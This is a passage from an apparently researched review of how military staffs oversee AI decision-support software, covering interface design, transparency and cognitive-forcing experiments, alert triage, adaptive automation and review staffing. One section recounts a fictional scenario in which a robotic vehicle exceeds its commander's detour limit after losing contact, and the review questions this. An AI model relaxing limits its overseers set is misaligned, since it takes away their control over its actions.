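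| Bad data | Officers report about 10 percent errors | Strongest explanation | The chatbot's conclusion was false; its inputs may have been sound |
| Skipped check | Supported by officers, denied by Israel | Supported by CNN's sources | Likely, since the analyst passed on a false claim |
| Over-trust in AI | Possible, but officers knew of the errors | Some reports allege it, with little public detail | Best supported of the three cases |
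| Command policy | Supported by officers' accounts | Supported by CNN's sources | Partly, as joint guidelines were reportedly missing |

There is some evidence in all three cases that command policy was a cause, and it helps explain some of the other causes. Leaders who demand more targets without adding analysts leave too little time for review, and leaders who accept unchecked data make warnings pointless. Automation bias seems most important in the case of the ship, where a person believed a machine's false statement. Training analysts to question chatbots might prevent another report like that one, but it would not correct a decade-old entry that people had put on a target list.

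More time for final approval would not necessarily have saved the school either. Ten officers could each have spent an hour on the same old record and all reached the same wrong answer. Someone needed to get a current image or refuse to strike without one. Waiting would not have risked losing the target, because the base, unlike a mobile launcher, could not move.

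## Which displays and explanations keep a commander informed?

The disregarded warnings in Minab suggest that a screen can show the decisive fact without changing what anyone does. Researchers have tried displays that show the system's limits, software that explains its output, and screens that withhold the machine's answer until a person has made a judgment. The experiments suggest that people catch more errors when they have something specific to check than when they have more to read. But most participants were students or online volunteers, and the designs they liked best were not always the ones that helped them most.

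### Drawing the limits of a situation

A planner's screen may show an aircraft's fuel, its position and the distance to the target, but the officer still has to combine them to work out whether the aircraft can reach the target and get home. *Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) proposed that displays should combine such information for the user. The designer first identifies what constrains the task, such as fuel, range and time, and then makes each constraint visible. For example, a ring on the map could mark how far the aircraft can fly and still return, so the officer can easily see which targets are out of reach.

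The approach builds on Rasmussen's distinction between skills, rules and knowledge. An officer uses a skill to follow a moving symbol, a rule to give a set response to a familiar cue, and knowledge to reason through something new. Reasoning is slow and takes up working memory, so a display should not make people reason about something they could see, but it should still support reasoning when the situation is unfamiliar.

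*Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) explains that older displays often held the necessary data but did not make the constraints stand out. The displays on the Vincennes had this problem, because the crew had to compare altitude readings to work out whether the airliner was climbing.

Researchers have also applied the idea to military command. Hall (2009) ran a laboratory experiment on a prototype for tactical operations, and Hall, Shattuck and Bennett (2012) compared two interfaces in *Evaluation of an Ecological Interface Design for Military Command and Control*. In an earlier patent application, *Graphical User Interface Using Perception-Action Icons and a Method Thereof*, Bennett and Shattuck (2007) wrote that results "unequivocally" favoured their graphical display over earlier methods, but inventors have an interest in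 making such a claim. According to a review by McIlroy and Stanton (2015), designers apply the framework in different ways, so a good result for one ecological display is weak evidence for another.

These displays can only show constraints that are in the data. A map can't outline a school that the database lists as part of a military base. Enemy intentions are also hard to display because they don't follow physical laws, as fuel use does. A launcher crew may drive off in ten minutes or stay for an hour. If the display draws a sharp line around a guess, an officer may mistake the guess for a fact.

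### Showing aims, reasons and expected results

When software recommends a plan, the officer also needs to understand the recommendation. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of transparency based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. For the suspected launcher, a transparent system might show:

| Level | What the system shows | Example |
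|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its aim and current plan | Strike the launcher with aircraft B before it leaves |
| 2 | Its reasons and the limits it considered | Aircraft B is the nearest with a suitable weapon |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | Arrival in six minutes, with a 70 percent chance that the launcher is still there |

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model with people who directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, the software recommended one plan and a backup. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the software's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

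Participants performed better and trusted the software more when it showed more information, and their response times and workload didn't increase. Chen's team reviews this and related experiments in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018). According to the review, people were best at both accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones when they saw all three levels.

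A replication separated information about uncertainty from the other predictions. Participants again performed best when they saw all the information, but this time they took longer to decide. In another experiment, people monitored a small robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. They understood the robot better when they saw its predictions as well as its reasons, but information about its uncertainty did not improve their understanding further.

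These results don't settle whether a screen should show uncertainty. The results may differ because uncertainty information helps when it can change a decision. Participants in the planning experiments could choose the backup plan if the first looked doubtful, while those who monitored the robot had less use for the information.

The planning experiments are encouraging, but the participants were college students, and much of the evidence comes from the team that developed the model. In Mercado's experiment, the software's first choice was wrong 37.5 percent of the time, so people had a strong reason to read the explanations. An officer whose system is wrong once in 200 cases may stop reading them.

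### When a reason helped but a timestamp did not

Another experiment from the same laboratory shows that extra information can cancel the benefit of an explanation. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues had 60 people aged 18 to 32 guide a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated town. Participants also watched for hostile targets, answered questions and read messages from a commander. Software called RoboLeader recommended 18 route changes over three missions, six of them wrong. The commander's messages contained the information participants needed to reject the wrong recommendations.

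One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw a brief reason for it, such as dense fog ahead. A third saw the recommendation, the reason and the age of the report behind the reason, such as one, four or six hours.

| What participants saw | Wrong advice accepted, out of 6 | Correct decisions, out of 18 | Trust, from 12 to 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 14.1 | 58.6 |
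| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 | 15.7 | 54.4 |
| Recommendation, reason and age | 2.65 | 14.7 | 61.6 |

People accepted about two thirds fewer wrong recommendations when they saw the reason, but most of this benefit disappeared when they also saw the report's age. The group that saw both accepted more than twice as many wrong recommendations as the group that saw only the reason, yet trusted RoboLeader significantly more.

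Wright and colleagues suggest that the age was ambiguous and that the extra information began to overwhelm people. Ambiguity seems the better explanation, because neither workload ratings nor eye-tracking measures differed significantly between the groups. A participant who learned that a fog report was four hours old still had to guess whether the fog had cleared.

In a second experiment, participants saw information about both the original route and the alternative, and RoboLeader's reasons had little effect on how often they accepted wrong advice. The report's age again seemed to make things worse. People probably gain less from an explanation when they can already see the relevant facts on the map.

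The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes a later study by Wright in which the benefit depended on the task. More transparency increased trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information. Higher trust is not necessarily an improvement, as the group that saw the report's age showed.

### Showing how old the data is and where it came from

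Screens should show the age of data, even if the convoy experiment seems to suggest otherwise. Minab is a strong reason to do so. But a date alone leaves the officer to work out whether the information is still good enough, which depends on what it describes. A six-hour-old position for a mobile launcher is nearly useless, while a building outline that old is usually fine.

A headquarters could set a maximum age for each kind of data and have the software flag anything older. For a building outline from 2013, the screen would show that the record is too old to use for a strike and which image is needed to update it. The officer would know what to do without having to interpret a number. This proposal is an inference from the convoy experiment, which did not test such limits.

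The source of a report matters because several reports may depend on the same faulty information, as may have happened with the two Patriot batteries that both reported a missile. A screen could group reports by original source so that three summaries of one radar track don't look like three sightings.

It should also mark conclusions that a language model wrote. In the case of the Chinese ship, a label would have given commanders a reason to ask what evidence the analyst had checked, though they might have learned to ignore the labels if nearly every report carried one.

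### Why an explanation can raise trust in wrong advice

An explanation can be accurate and still support the wrong decision. Suppose software mistakes a school bus for a launcher and recommends striking it with aircraft B because the aircraft is close and has enough fuel. Both statements about the aircraft are true, and an officer who checks them will become more confident in the strike, even though neither is evidence that the target is a launcher.

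People may also treat an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without checking its content. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which explanations failed to reduce over-reliance and sometimes made it worse. People often save effort by judging an answer on how sensible it looks. This is a particular problem with language models because they can write a fluent justification for almost anything.

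The convoy experiment had the opposite result, probably because its explanations were easy to check. If RoboLeader recommended a detour to avoid fog and the commander had just reported that the route was clear, the commander could see from the stated reason that the recommendation was mistaken. An explanation is most useful when it includes a specific claim that the officer can check against independent information.

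*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) reports that, across the wider research, explanations and uncertainty estimates often have mixed and inconsistent effects on decisions. This is a reason to test an explanation on the task where officers will use it, and to include cases where the software is wrong. A headquarters that only asks officers whether the explanations help could choose a more persuasive system over a safer one.

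### Asking for a person's judgment first

Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions. Medicine and aviation use similar methods, including checklists and a rule that a doctor must consider an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

Buçinca and colleagues, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), tested three versions with 199 online participants. They looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in each, and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Otherwise, it overlooked that ingredient and recommended replacing another one.

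Some participants saw the AI's advice and explanation immediately, in some cases with a statement of how confident it was. The cognitive forcing groups had to do one of three things:

- **Decide first:** they gave their own answer, then saw the advice and could change their minds.
- **Wait:** they looked at the picture for 30 seconds before the advice appeared.
- **Ask:** they saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

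The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove. The last row is an estimate from the other two:

| Questions | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (estimated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. It did not improve overall accuracy, apparently because people also rejected some good advice. All the groups did worse than the AI would have done alone.

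The experiment doesn't show that the explanations caused the over-reliance, because every group that saw the advice also saw an explanation. The confidence statement made no significant difference to people who saw the advice immediately. Results didn't differ significantly between the three forcing designs either, so they don't show which one a headquarters should use.

Whether cognitive forcing is worthwhile depends on how accurate the software is and which mistakes matter most. By these estimates, it gained 19 correct answers for every 100 cases of wrong advice and lost 5 for every 100 cases of right advice. If the software is right 95 percent of the time, cognitive forcing would gain about one correct answer and lose nearly five over 100 recommendations. It would then be worth using only if following wrong advice were at least five times as harmful as rejecting right advice. That could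 easily be true when planning a strike near civilians, but not when choosing a supply route that someone can correct later.

Cognitive forcing also takes time. In the earlier example of a queue receiving 12 recommendations an hour, adding 30 seconds to each four-minute review would raise the average time to a decision from 20 minutes to 45. The increase would be smaller if officers used the pause for work they would otherwise do later.

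Users rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less on average, but those differences were not statistically significant. People who enjoy demanding mental work liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less, although they benefited most from them. When the AI was wrong, participants generally performed best with the systems they trusted and liked least.

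Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. A headquarters could reserve it for strikes near civilians or recommendations based on conflicting evidence. But software can't reliably identify its own most convincing mistakes, so the headquarters would also need to use cognitive forcing in some ordinary cases chosen at random.

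### Tests with language models and military users

An officer can guess the main ingredient of a meal before seeing a machine's answer, but drafting a whole plan first would defeat the purpose of the software. For plans, asking about the assumptions may be more practical. Ghosh and colleagues tried this in an experiment with 214 people in July and August 2025. Participants reviewed plans and drafts that a language model had written for five office tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing or illogical step.

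One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps, and another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. The group that only looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and its questions did not increase cognitive load. People rated the what-if question as more helpful, but the group that answered only that question missed the most errors.

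Ghosh and colleagues conclude that questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the what-if group, not with people who answered no questions. It seems that a badly chosen question may be no better than none. A question about the weather assumed in an attack plan might have drawn attention to the kind of error in DASH 2, where software overlooked cloud.

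Conklin and colleagues describe a 2025 study of cybersecurity analysts who used language models in a live operations centre. The analysts mostly used the models to make sense of events and gather context, not to make final decisions. The study recommended that the software present evidence instead of recommendations. This would suit an intelligence cell, but a commander with three minutes to choose an aircraft may need a recommendation too.

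The recent experiments with military users were not designed to find the best display. All the West Point cadets in the study by Kahn and colleagues gave their own answer before they saw advice, so we can't tell how much answering first protected them from automation bias. In the Israeli study, the extra detail that closed the gap between AI and human intelligence may have helped participants judge the strikes better or just made the AI more persuasive.

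*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) is about language models that run without an outside connection. It argues that evaluations should cover the human side of the interaction as well as the model's accuracy. Measuring user experience is useful, but a test of human review also has to count the errors that users catch.

### Ranking alerts without hiding the important ones

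A display that presents each recommendation well won't help an officer who has too many to open. Suppose 100 alerts arrive, five of them are serious, and the officer has time for 20. If the officer opens 20 at random, they will find one serious alert on average. A ranking that places four of the five in the top 20 is a large improvement, but it makes the officer very unlikely to look at the fifth.

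Repeated false alarms slow people's responses to real ones and can make people stop checking alarms altogether. Conklin and colleagues cite research in which 85 to 99.4 percent of alarms in clinical settings were invalid, and intensive-care nurses faced up to 350 alarms per bed per day. It may be sensible to ignore an alert that has been wrong hundreds of times, but doing so is dangerous when the alert is right.

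Most systems rank alerts by risk or by the software's confidence. Conklin and colleagues propose that submarine software should also take into account how busy the sailor is. It would estimate this from data the boat already records, such as its depth, nearby vessels and recent manoeuvres. More than 15 tracked vessels, for example, would count as a high load. When the sailor is busy, low-value alerts would wait or be left to the software. The software would interrupt more readily when the risk of intrusion was higher.

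Depending on the risk and the sailor's workload, the software could handle an alert itself, ask the sailor to check one step, request a full review, or send the case to specialists ashore. A submerged boat may have no communications, so it can't always send cases ashore. A headquarters could adapt the idea by estimating workload from the number of units in combat and the decisions already waiting. No one has yet shown that such data predicts how well people review alerts, and Conklin and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to test.

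They also recognise that the system could encourage complacency by handling too much itself, so they require it to log every alert it hides and have people regularly review a sample. Random sampling is important because the software may assign high confidence to its worst errors. But if ten of 1,000 hidden alerts are serious and reviewers check 50 at random, they have only a 40 percent chance of seeing any of the ten. Sampling over several weeks can reveal a recurring problem, but reviewers can't rely on it to catch each serious alert.

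### Briefing a person who has to take over

An officer who takes over from software, or from a colleague at the end of a watch, needs a different display from someone reviewing a single target. The display should pick out the few facts that matter now, because an officer given only a list of everything that happened overnight has to search for them.

Endsley's three levels provide a sensible order for a briefing, which should also cover what the software is about to do on its own. Before the Patriot crew in Iraq moved its launchers to ready, the most important fact was that the battery was in automatic mode. A system's mode needs to appear beside the control it affects, not only in a briefing that someone may have forgotten.

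Some of the best evidence on structured handovers comes from medicine. In 2014, Amy Starmer and colleagues published a study of nine hospitals that introduced a standard method for handing patients over to the next doctor. The outgoing doctor described how ill the patient was, what had happened, what remained to be done and what might go wrong. The incoming doctor then summarised the case aloud. Medical errors fell by 23 percent, and handovers didn't take significantly longer.

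That study compared the hospitals before and after a programme that also included training, so the briefing format may explain only part of the improvement. A military officer may also have to take over without warning, when there is no time for a conversation. But having the incoming officer summarise the situation is easy to try, and it would expose some misunderstandings that a well-written screen would not.

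### A screen for one target

Suppose an officer has to review the suspected launcher, which may leave in ten minutes. The screen first shows the drone video and a map, without a yellow box or a recommendation. The officer chooses "launcher", "something else" or "cannot tell". The software shows its recommendation to strike with aircraft B only after the officer has chosen.

Three short lines give the aim, the reasons and the expected result. Each reason links to the video or radar track behind it, and reports that share a source appear as one. Below the three lines, a bar represents the ten minutes. The aircraft's flight takes up six of them, and the remaining four shrink as the officer works. The map shows the area the weapon could damage, the nearby buildings and the friendly patrol.

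A red line across the buildings shows that their data is older than the headquarters allows. The "approve" button stays locked until either someone adds a current image or a commander with the necessary authority accepts the risk and records why. Finally, the officer has to identify which assumptions on a short list the plan makes, such as that the patrol will stay south of the road.

The evidence for these features varies:

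| Feature | Evidence | Main cost or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's judgment first | Buçinca's online experiment | Takes time and may lead people to reject good advice |
| Aim, reasons and expected result | Mercado's experiment and a replication | Software made frequent errors; the replication found slower decisions |
| Reasons that people can check | Wright's first convoy experiment | Little effect when people had more information |
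| Time bar and damage area | Ecological design, including laboratory work on command displays | Can show only constraints that are in the data |
| Question about assumptions | Ghosh's experiment with office tasks | Not significantly better than no question |
| Grouped sources and a limit on data age | Inference from Patriot, Minab and the convoy experiment | No direct test of this design |

None of the experiments in the table took place in a working command post or tested the features together. A screen with all the features could be worse than one with two or three. In four minutes, the officer can answer a question about the vehicle, but may not have time to also read the reasons, find a new image and consider the assumptions. For a target that can't move, such as the base in Minab, the officer could do all of this.

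The locked button would probably be the least popular feature, because it stops officers in a hurry. It would also have made the warnings in Minab harder to ignore. But someone would still need the authority to unlock it in an emergency, and a commander who wants more targets could use that authority every time.

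## How can work be divided so that people can keep up?

A locked "approve" button can make an officer stop, but it doesn't give the officer more time. If recommendations still arrive faster than people can judge them, a headquarters has to move tasks to the software, limit how many cases reach people, or add staff. Researchers have studied how to divide tasks between people and software for decades, mostly in small simulations. There is much less research on limiting cases or adding staff in a headquarters, so the argument for these measures rests more on arithmetic and civilian practice.

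### Shifting tasks when people are busy

Adaptive automation gives the machine more work when a person is overloaded and returns that work to the person when the workload drops. For example, an analyst might label vehicles by hand on a quiet night, and the software would take over the labeling when an attack begins. This could relieve overload without leaving the analyst out of practice.

The system needs a trigger. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, describe four basic types, which designers can also combine:

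| Trigger | How it might work in a headquarters | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Software takes over labelling when the enemy launches missiles | Designers must foresee the event, and the analyst may be coping well |
| Performance | Software steps in after an officer misses several changes on the map | The officer has already started to fail |
| Physiological signals | Heart rate or pupil size suggests overload | Signals are noisy and differ between people |
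| A model of the operator | Software predicts overload from the tasks under way | The model treats everyone alike |

Physiological triggers for automation are probably the furthest from use. In a US Army study, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) write that turning raw physiological signals into decisions about when to automate is not yet technically feasible.

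Parasuraman and colleagues tested a performance trigger on 16 people, who supervised a simulated drone and a ground vehicle in five-minute missions. Participants also answered radio messages and watched a map for icons that moved. In the fixed condition, target-recognition software came on halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, it came on at the same point, but only for people who had noticed fewer than half of the map changes so far. The scores for the second half of the mission were:

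| Measure | No automation | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 23% | 43% | 58% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 30% | 58% | 66% |
| Workload rating for the mission | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The experiment is good evidence that automating target recognition helps a busy operator, but weak evidence that adapting the automation to each person helps further. The adaptive condition appears to do best, although its lead on the questions was not statistically significant. The software came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, so people in the two conditions nearly always got the same help at the same moment. The trigger can therefore hardly explain a gap of 15 percentage points in noticing map changes.

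Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, tested having a person and a computer take turns on a schedule instead of switching in response to a trigger. People did a simulated task while also monitoring a gauge. The computer took over some of the main task for 20, 40 or 60 percent of the time, at a low, intermediate or high level of automation. The researchers compared this with fully manual and fully automatic control. A thesis abstract that appears to describe the same experiment, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, reports 30 participants.

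In Kaber and Endsley's experiment, people did the main task best at a low level of automation called batch processing, in which a person chooses the actions and the computer carries them out. Intermediate levels gave them better situation awareness but didn't improve performance or reduce workload. When the computer worked for more of the time, people's workload felt lighter and they monitored a gauge better. No combination of automation level and computer working time was best for everything. Johnson (2025) cites the experiment as showing that intermediate and adaptive automation improved performance, which is more favorable than Kaber and Endsley's own summary.

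For a headquarters, the result suggests automating the execution of decisions first. An officer could choose the plan while software books the tankers and sends the messages. The officer would still need to know which message sets off an irreversible action.

### When the software takes over without asking

Adaptive automation can surprise the person it is supposed to help. Vogl and colleagues had 24 Army aviators do four tasks at once on a desktop simulator. When a computer model estimated that a pilot was overloaded, the software either suggested automating a task or automated it without the pilot's approval.

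Pilots averaged 0.84 out of 1 on questions about their understanding of the situation when they controlled the handover between themselves and the software, and 0.64 when the software controlled it. Their workload ratings were almost the same. One of the questions asked which tasks the software had recently been doing, which is easier to answer for a pilot who made the handover. The tactical director in Iraq lacked this narrow kind of understanding when he ordered the Patriot launchers to ready.

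The pilots also spent less time looking at automated tasks when they had chosen to automate them. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as well-founded trust. It could equally be complacency, because the software was designed to score only 80 to 85 percent on each task.

Handing over a task can also add to a person's workload. In three experiments with 120 people in total, *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences* (Rowan, 2023) found that workload remained higher for a time after a task passed between person and machine. Software that reassigns tasks at every brief rise in workload could therefore make the problem worse. It seems safer for the software to change the division of work rarely and ask the person first, except in emergencies, though each request gives a busy person one more decision to make.

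### Calling a play

Another option is to let people decide which tasks to hand over to the software. Miller and Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, call this adaptable automation, as opposed to adaptive automation, in which the system decides. They propose that a supervisor delegate to software much as they would to a human subordinate, using a shared "playbook" like a sports team's.

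A play is a named task that the software can break down into smaller ones. Suppose an officer calls "watch the bridge". The officer can leave the details to the software or set limits, such as using two drones, staying three kilometres from the border and stopping at dawn. The software then picks the drones and plans their routes. An officer who cares about one of those routes can specify it and delegate the rest.

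Miller and Parasuraman built a prototype for planning drone missions. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested the idea in three experiments in which people played capture the flag with up to eight simulated robots. Participants used plays, steered robots from point to point, or did both, and the flexible interface improved performance. The OFFSET commander who directed more than 100 robots also worked largely by calling prepared tactics.

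Plays work best in the situations their designers had in mind. When none fits, an officer may call the closest one out of habit, or may be out of practice at directing the robots individually. Language models could let officers describe a new play in ordinary words, but this would lose some of the benefit of fixed names, whose meanings everyone has rehearsed.

### Commanding machines by intent

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to delegate whole missions. Their model is mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to achieve the goal. They offer it as a replacement for "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate on autonomous weapons that they define as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. Constant oversight requires a radio link that an enemy can jam, and it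 slows the machine down.

In a fictional example, a robotic vehicle takes a wounded soldier to hospital. It offers three routes, and the commander picks one partly hidden by trees. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed, and to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. The vehicle repeats the mission back and sets off.

Dust then forces the vehicle to slow down, which adds 2 or 3 percent, so it handles this itself. A fallen tree then requires a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when the message finally arrives.

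This would suit an overloaded staff, because the commander makes one careful decision instead of supervising the whole drive. However, the system relaxed the 5 percent limit the first time the limit mattered. Hepworth and colleagues see the detour as initiative that a good subordinate would show, which is reasonable for an evacuation. It would be much more worrying if a strike system relaxed a limit on civilian harm because it had lost contact.

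Commanders would need to specify which limits a machine may exceed when it can't contact them, and which it must never exceed. Kate Devitt, who introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, proposed setting out in advance what a system may do in different scenarios, much as patients leave instructions for their doctors.

Nobody has tested the new proposal in an experiment. An earlier assessment found that machines could only partly follow a commander's intent. Hepworth and colleagues change that answer from "partly" to "yes", based largely on a scenario they wrote themselves. They also acknowledge that researchers haven't yet defined or measured a machine's understanding of a shared mission.

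### Will fast AI centralise command?

Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, worry that technology will end mission command among people. Between the world wars, the German army gave junior leaders more freedom because battles were moving too fast and too far from headquarters. Its general staff became important for handling the growing amount of information. Modern networks let a distant general watch a squad in real time, and the general may be tempted to direct it.

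They note that in Afghanistan, the commander of the whole theatre often had to approve targets even when a squad or platoon carried out the operation. They fear that leaders will treat AI as an oracle and bypass their staff, whose experience would help them judge its advice.

This is an argument from history, and better networks don't force anyone to centralise. But centralised command is compatible with delegating to machines, because a general who can state intent directly to machines has less need for the colonels in between. The general would then receive every exception the machines couldn't handle, and fewer people would be there to object to the plan. Delegating to machines would reduce a commander's workload only if other officers had the authority to deal with most of those exceptions.

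### Sorting decisions by stakes

A headquarters can also focus its review on the decisions where mistakes would do the most harm. Suppose it receives 100 recommendations an hour. Ten are for strikes, and 90 are for moving sensors or supplies, which is usually reversible. Reviewing each one for 12 minutes would take 20 staff hours for every hour of operations.

Instead, officers spend 12 minutes on each of the ten strike recommendations that arrive every hour. They also check a random nine of the 90 other recommendations, spending four minutes on each. The strikes take two staff hours and the others take 36 minutes, for a total of 2.6 staff hours every hour. If each reviewer is busy no more than 70 percent of the time, the headquarters needs four on duty, or 12 across three eight-hour shifts.

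To estimate the errors this would miss, suppose that 3 percent of recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors in what they check. An eight-hour watch would produce about 22 errors among the 720 routine recommendations:

| Routine recommendations checked | Staff hours per hour, including strikes | Reviewers on duty | Routine errors missed per watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 | 4 | 20 |
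| 25% | 3.5 | 5 | 17 |
| 50% | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| 100% | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Reviewers would miss about one error in the strikes every two watches. That may still be too many, but a headquarters that accepts 20 misdirected trucks can spend more time reviewing strikes.

Sampling one in ten catches fewer than two of the 22 routine errors, but it can show that the software has got worse. If the error rate rose to 10 percent, reviewers would find about six errors a watch instead of two.

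The most dangerous mistake is to class a high-stakes case as routine. If one in 100 of the "routine" recommendations were high-stakes, there would be about seven in each watch, and the sample would usually include one or none of them. Before the Minab strike, analysts at US Central Command set priorities by the threat each target posed to US forces. A rule based on the harm from an error would instead have treated every strike that relied on old data as high-stakes. The software's own confidence would be a poor basis for sorting decisions, as it is for hiding alerts.

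Medicine provides some evidence that sorting can work. In 2023, Kristina Lång and colleagues published a trial of breast cancer screening with more than 80,000 Swedish women. Normally, two radiologists read each scan. In the trial, AI scored the scans of half the women. Two radiologists read the scans with the highest scores, and one read the rest. This cut the number of readings by 44 percent, and the radiologists found at least as many cancers. But a person still read every scan, and hospitals can later find out which cancers they missed, which armies often can't do with targets.

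### Limits on pace and volume

In the same example, four reviewers who are busy 70 percent of the time together provide 168 minutes of review an hour. Sampling takes 36 of those minutes, which leaves 132, enough to review 11 strikes.

If the software proposes 20 strikes, the headquarters can make nine of them wait, find more reviewers, or shorten each review to under seven minutes. Shortening the reviews is the easiest option, and people outside the room are least likely to notice it. A limit set in advance would prevent this. The software would submit the 11 most important proposals for review and log the rest. Only a named commander could raise the limit, and only for a stated time.

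Some real targets would escape as a result, and the army would lose some of the software's speed. No published experiment seems to have tested such a limit in a headquarters, so it's hard to know whether commanders would keep to it under pressure. A launcher that will leave in ten minutes also can't have a 12-minute review, even if there are few other cases. Whether people should stop approving each shot in such situations is a separate dispute.

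### Second reviewers and larger staffs

A second reviewer could reduce missed errors if the two worked independently. If each catches 80 percent of errors, together they miss 4 percent, compared with 20 percent for one reviewer. In the example, wrong strikes would get through about once every ten watches instead of once every two. Reviewing each strike twice would require seven reviewers on duty instead of four.

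Two people looking at the same screen often make the same mistake. Adding a partner didn't help the students in Skitka's flight experiment, and a second Patriot battery only made everyone more confident in a false track. The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict and should use a different source where possible. If the target is a building, one officer might check the target record while another looks at a new image without knowing what is in the record.

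Dividing the checking among specialists can also help. An officer who checks only imagery will get faster and learn how the software tends to fail. But someone still has to look at the whole plan, since three specialists can each approve their own part and miss a conflict between the parts.

Adding reviewers helps only if they know the job. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*, reports on a study in which RAND, a research organisation, recommends short certificates that people can combine to build their AI skills over time. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, writes that getting leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Comfort alone is a questionable goal, because an officer can be comfortable with a system without knowing when it fails.

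### Rehearsing machine failures

People learn more about a system's limits from its failures than from watching it work. In 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who saw it make wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely.

In *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, Stassis (2026) reports that former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall has argued that simulations and exercises will be key to building trust between operators and the drones that fly alongside fighter jets. Whether that trust is justified depends on what happens in the simulation. If the drones always perform well, crews will learn to rely on them but not when to stop. Patriot trainers now use the mistaken shots in Iraq for this reason.

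A headquarters should rehearse at least two kinds of failure. In the first, the software shuts down and the staff has to choose which work to continue by hand. In the second, the software keeps running but gives wrong answers, such as an outdated building outline or a plan that wrongly assumes clear weather. The second drill is harder to run but probably more valuable, because the screen shows no sign that people need to take over.

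Airports already do something similar. During normal work, software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then notifies the screener that it was a test. This gives screeners practice with rare threats and lets managers measure how many they catch. A headquarters could plant false recommendations in the same way, but it would need to block them from leading to a real order. It should probably stop the tests during heavy fighting, because they take up review time.

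### What the National Academies asked for in 2022

Many of these questions appear in *Human-AI Teaming*, a 2022 report by the US National Academies. The Air Force Research Laboratory requested it, and Endsley chaired the committee. It set out research needs over the following decade and beyond, from situation awareness to training. Four years later, progress on several of the main ones is uneven:

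| Research need | Progress since 2022 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| How human and AI biases affect decisions | Experiments with cadets, Israeli personnel and people in nine countries | Partly; the tasks were short |
| What AI should explain, and when | New tests of questions and explanations with language models | Partly; few involved command staffs |
| When to change the level of automation, and who decides | Vogl's study of pilots and Rowan's experiments | Partly; only in simulators |
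| Realistic tests of people and AI together | The Air Force's DASH and MASH experiments | Partly; no published rate of errors caught |
| Training for people who work with AI | Proposals and new courses | Mostly not; little evidence on what works |
| Testing and supervising AI that changes after people start using it | A 2026 review of testing practices for AI agents | No; the review left supervision for future research |

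None of the needs in the table has been fully met, which is unsurprising four years into a much longer programme. But the number of Maven users doubled in less than a year, so armies are deciding how to divide the work before most of the evidence exists. The Air Force is well placed to fill one of the gaps, because the wing of its laboratory that commissioned the report also collected workload data in DASH. If it published that data with the number of planted errors that crews caught, other headquarters could replace the invented 3 and 80 percent in the staffing example with real figures.

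## Should a person approve each decision when the pace is too fast to judge?

Larger staffs and limits on volume give officers more time, but they can't slow an incoming missile. Some military writers conclude that in fast combat people should set the rules beforehand and stop approving each action. Others think war is too unpredictable for preset rules, and others that approval is often a formality that hides who really made the decision. The case for dropping individual approval is strong in missile defence, where the enemy sets the pace, but weak for planned strikes, where commanders usually set it. US policy requires human judgment over the use of force but not approval of each shot. Countries at the UN have only agreed to start developing rules.

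### How people fall behind

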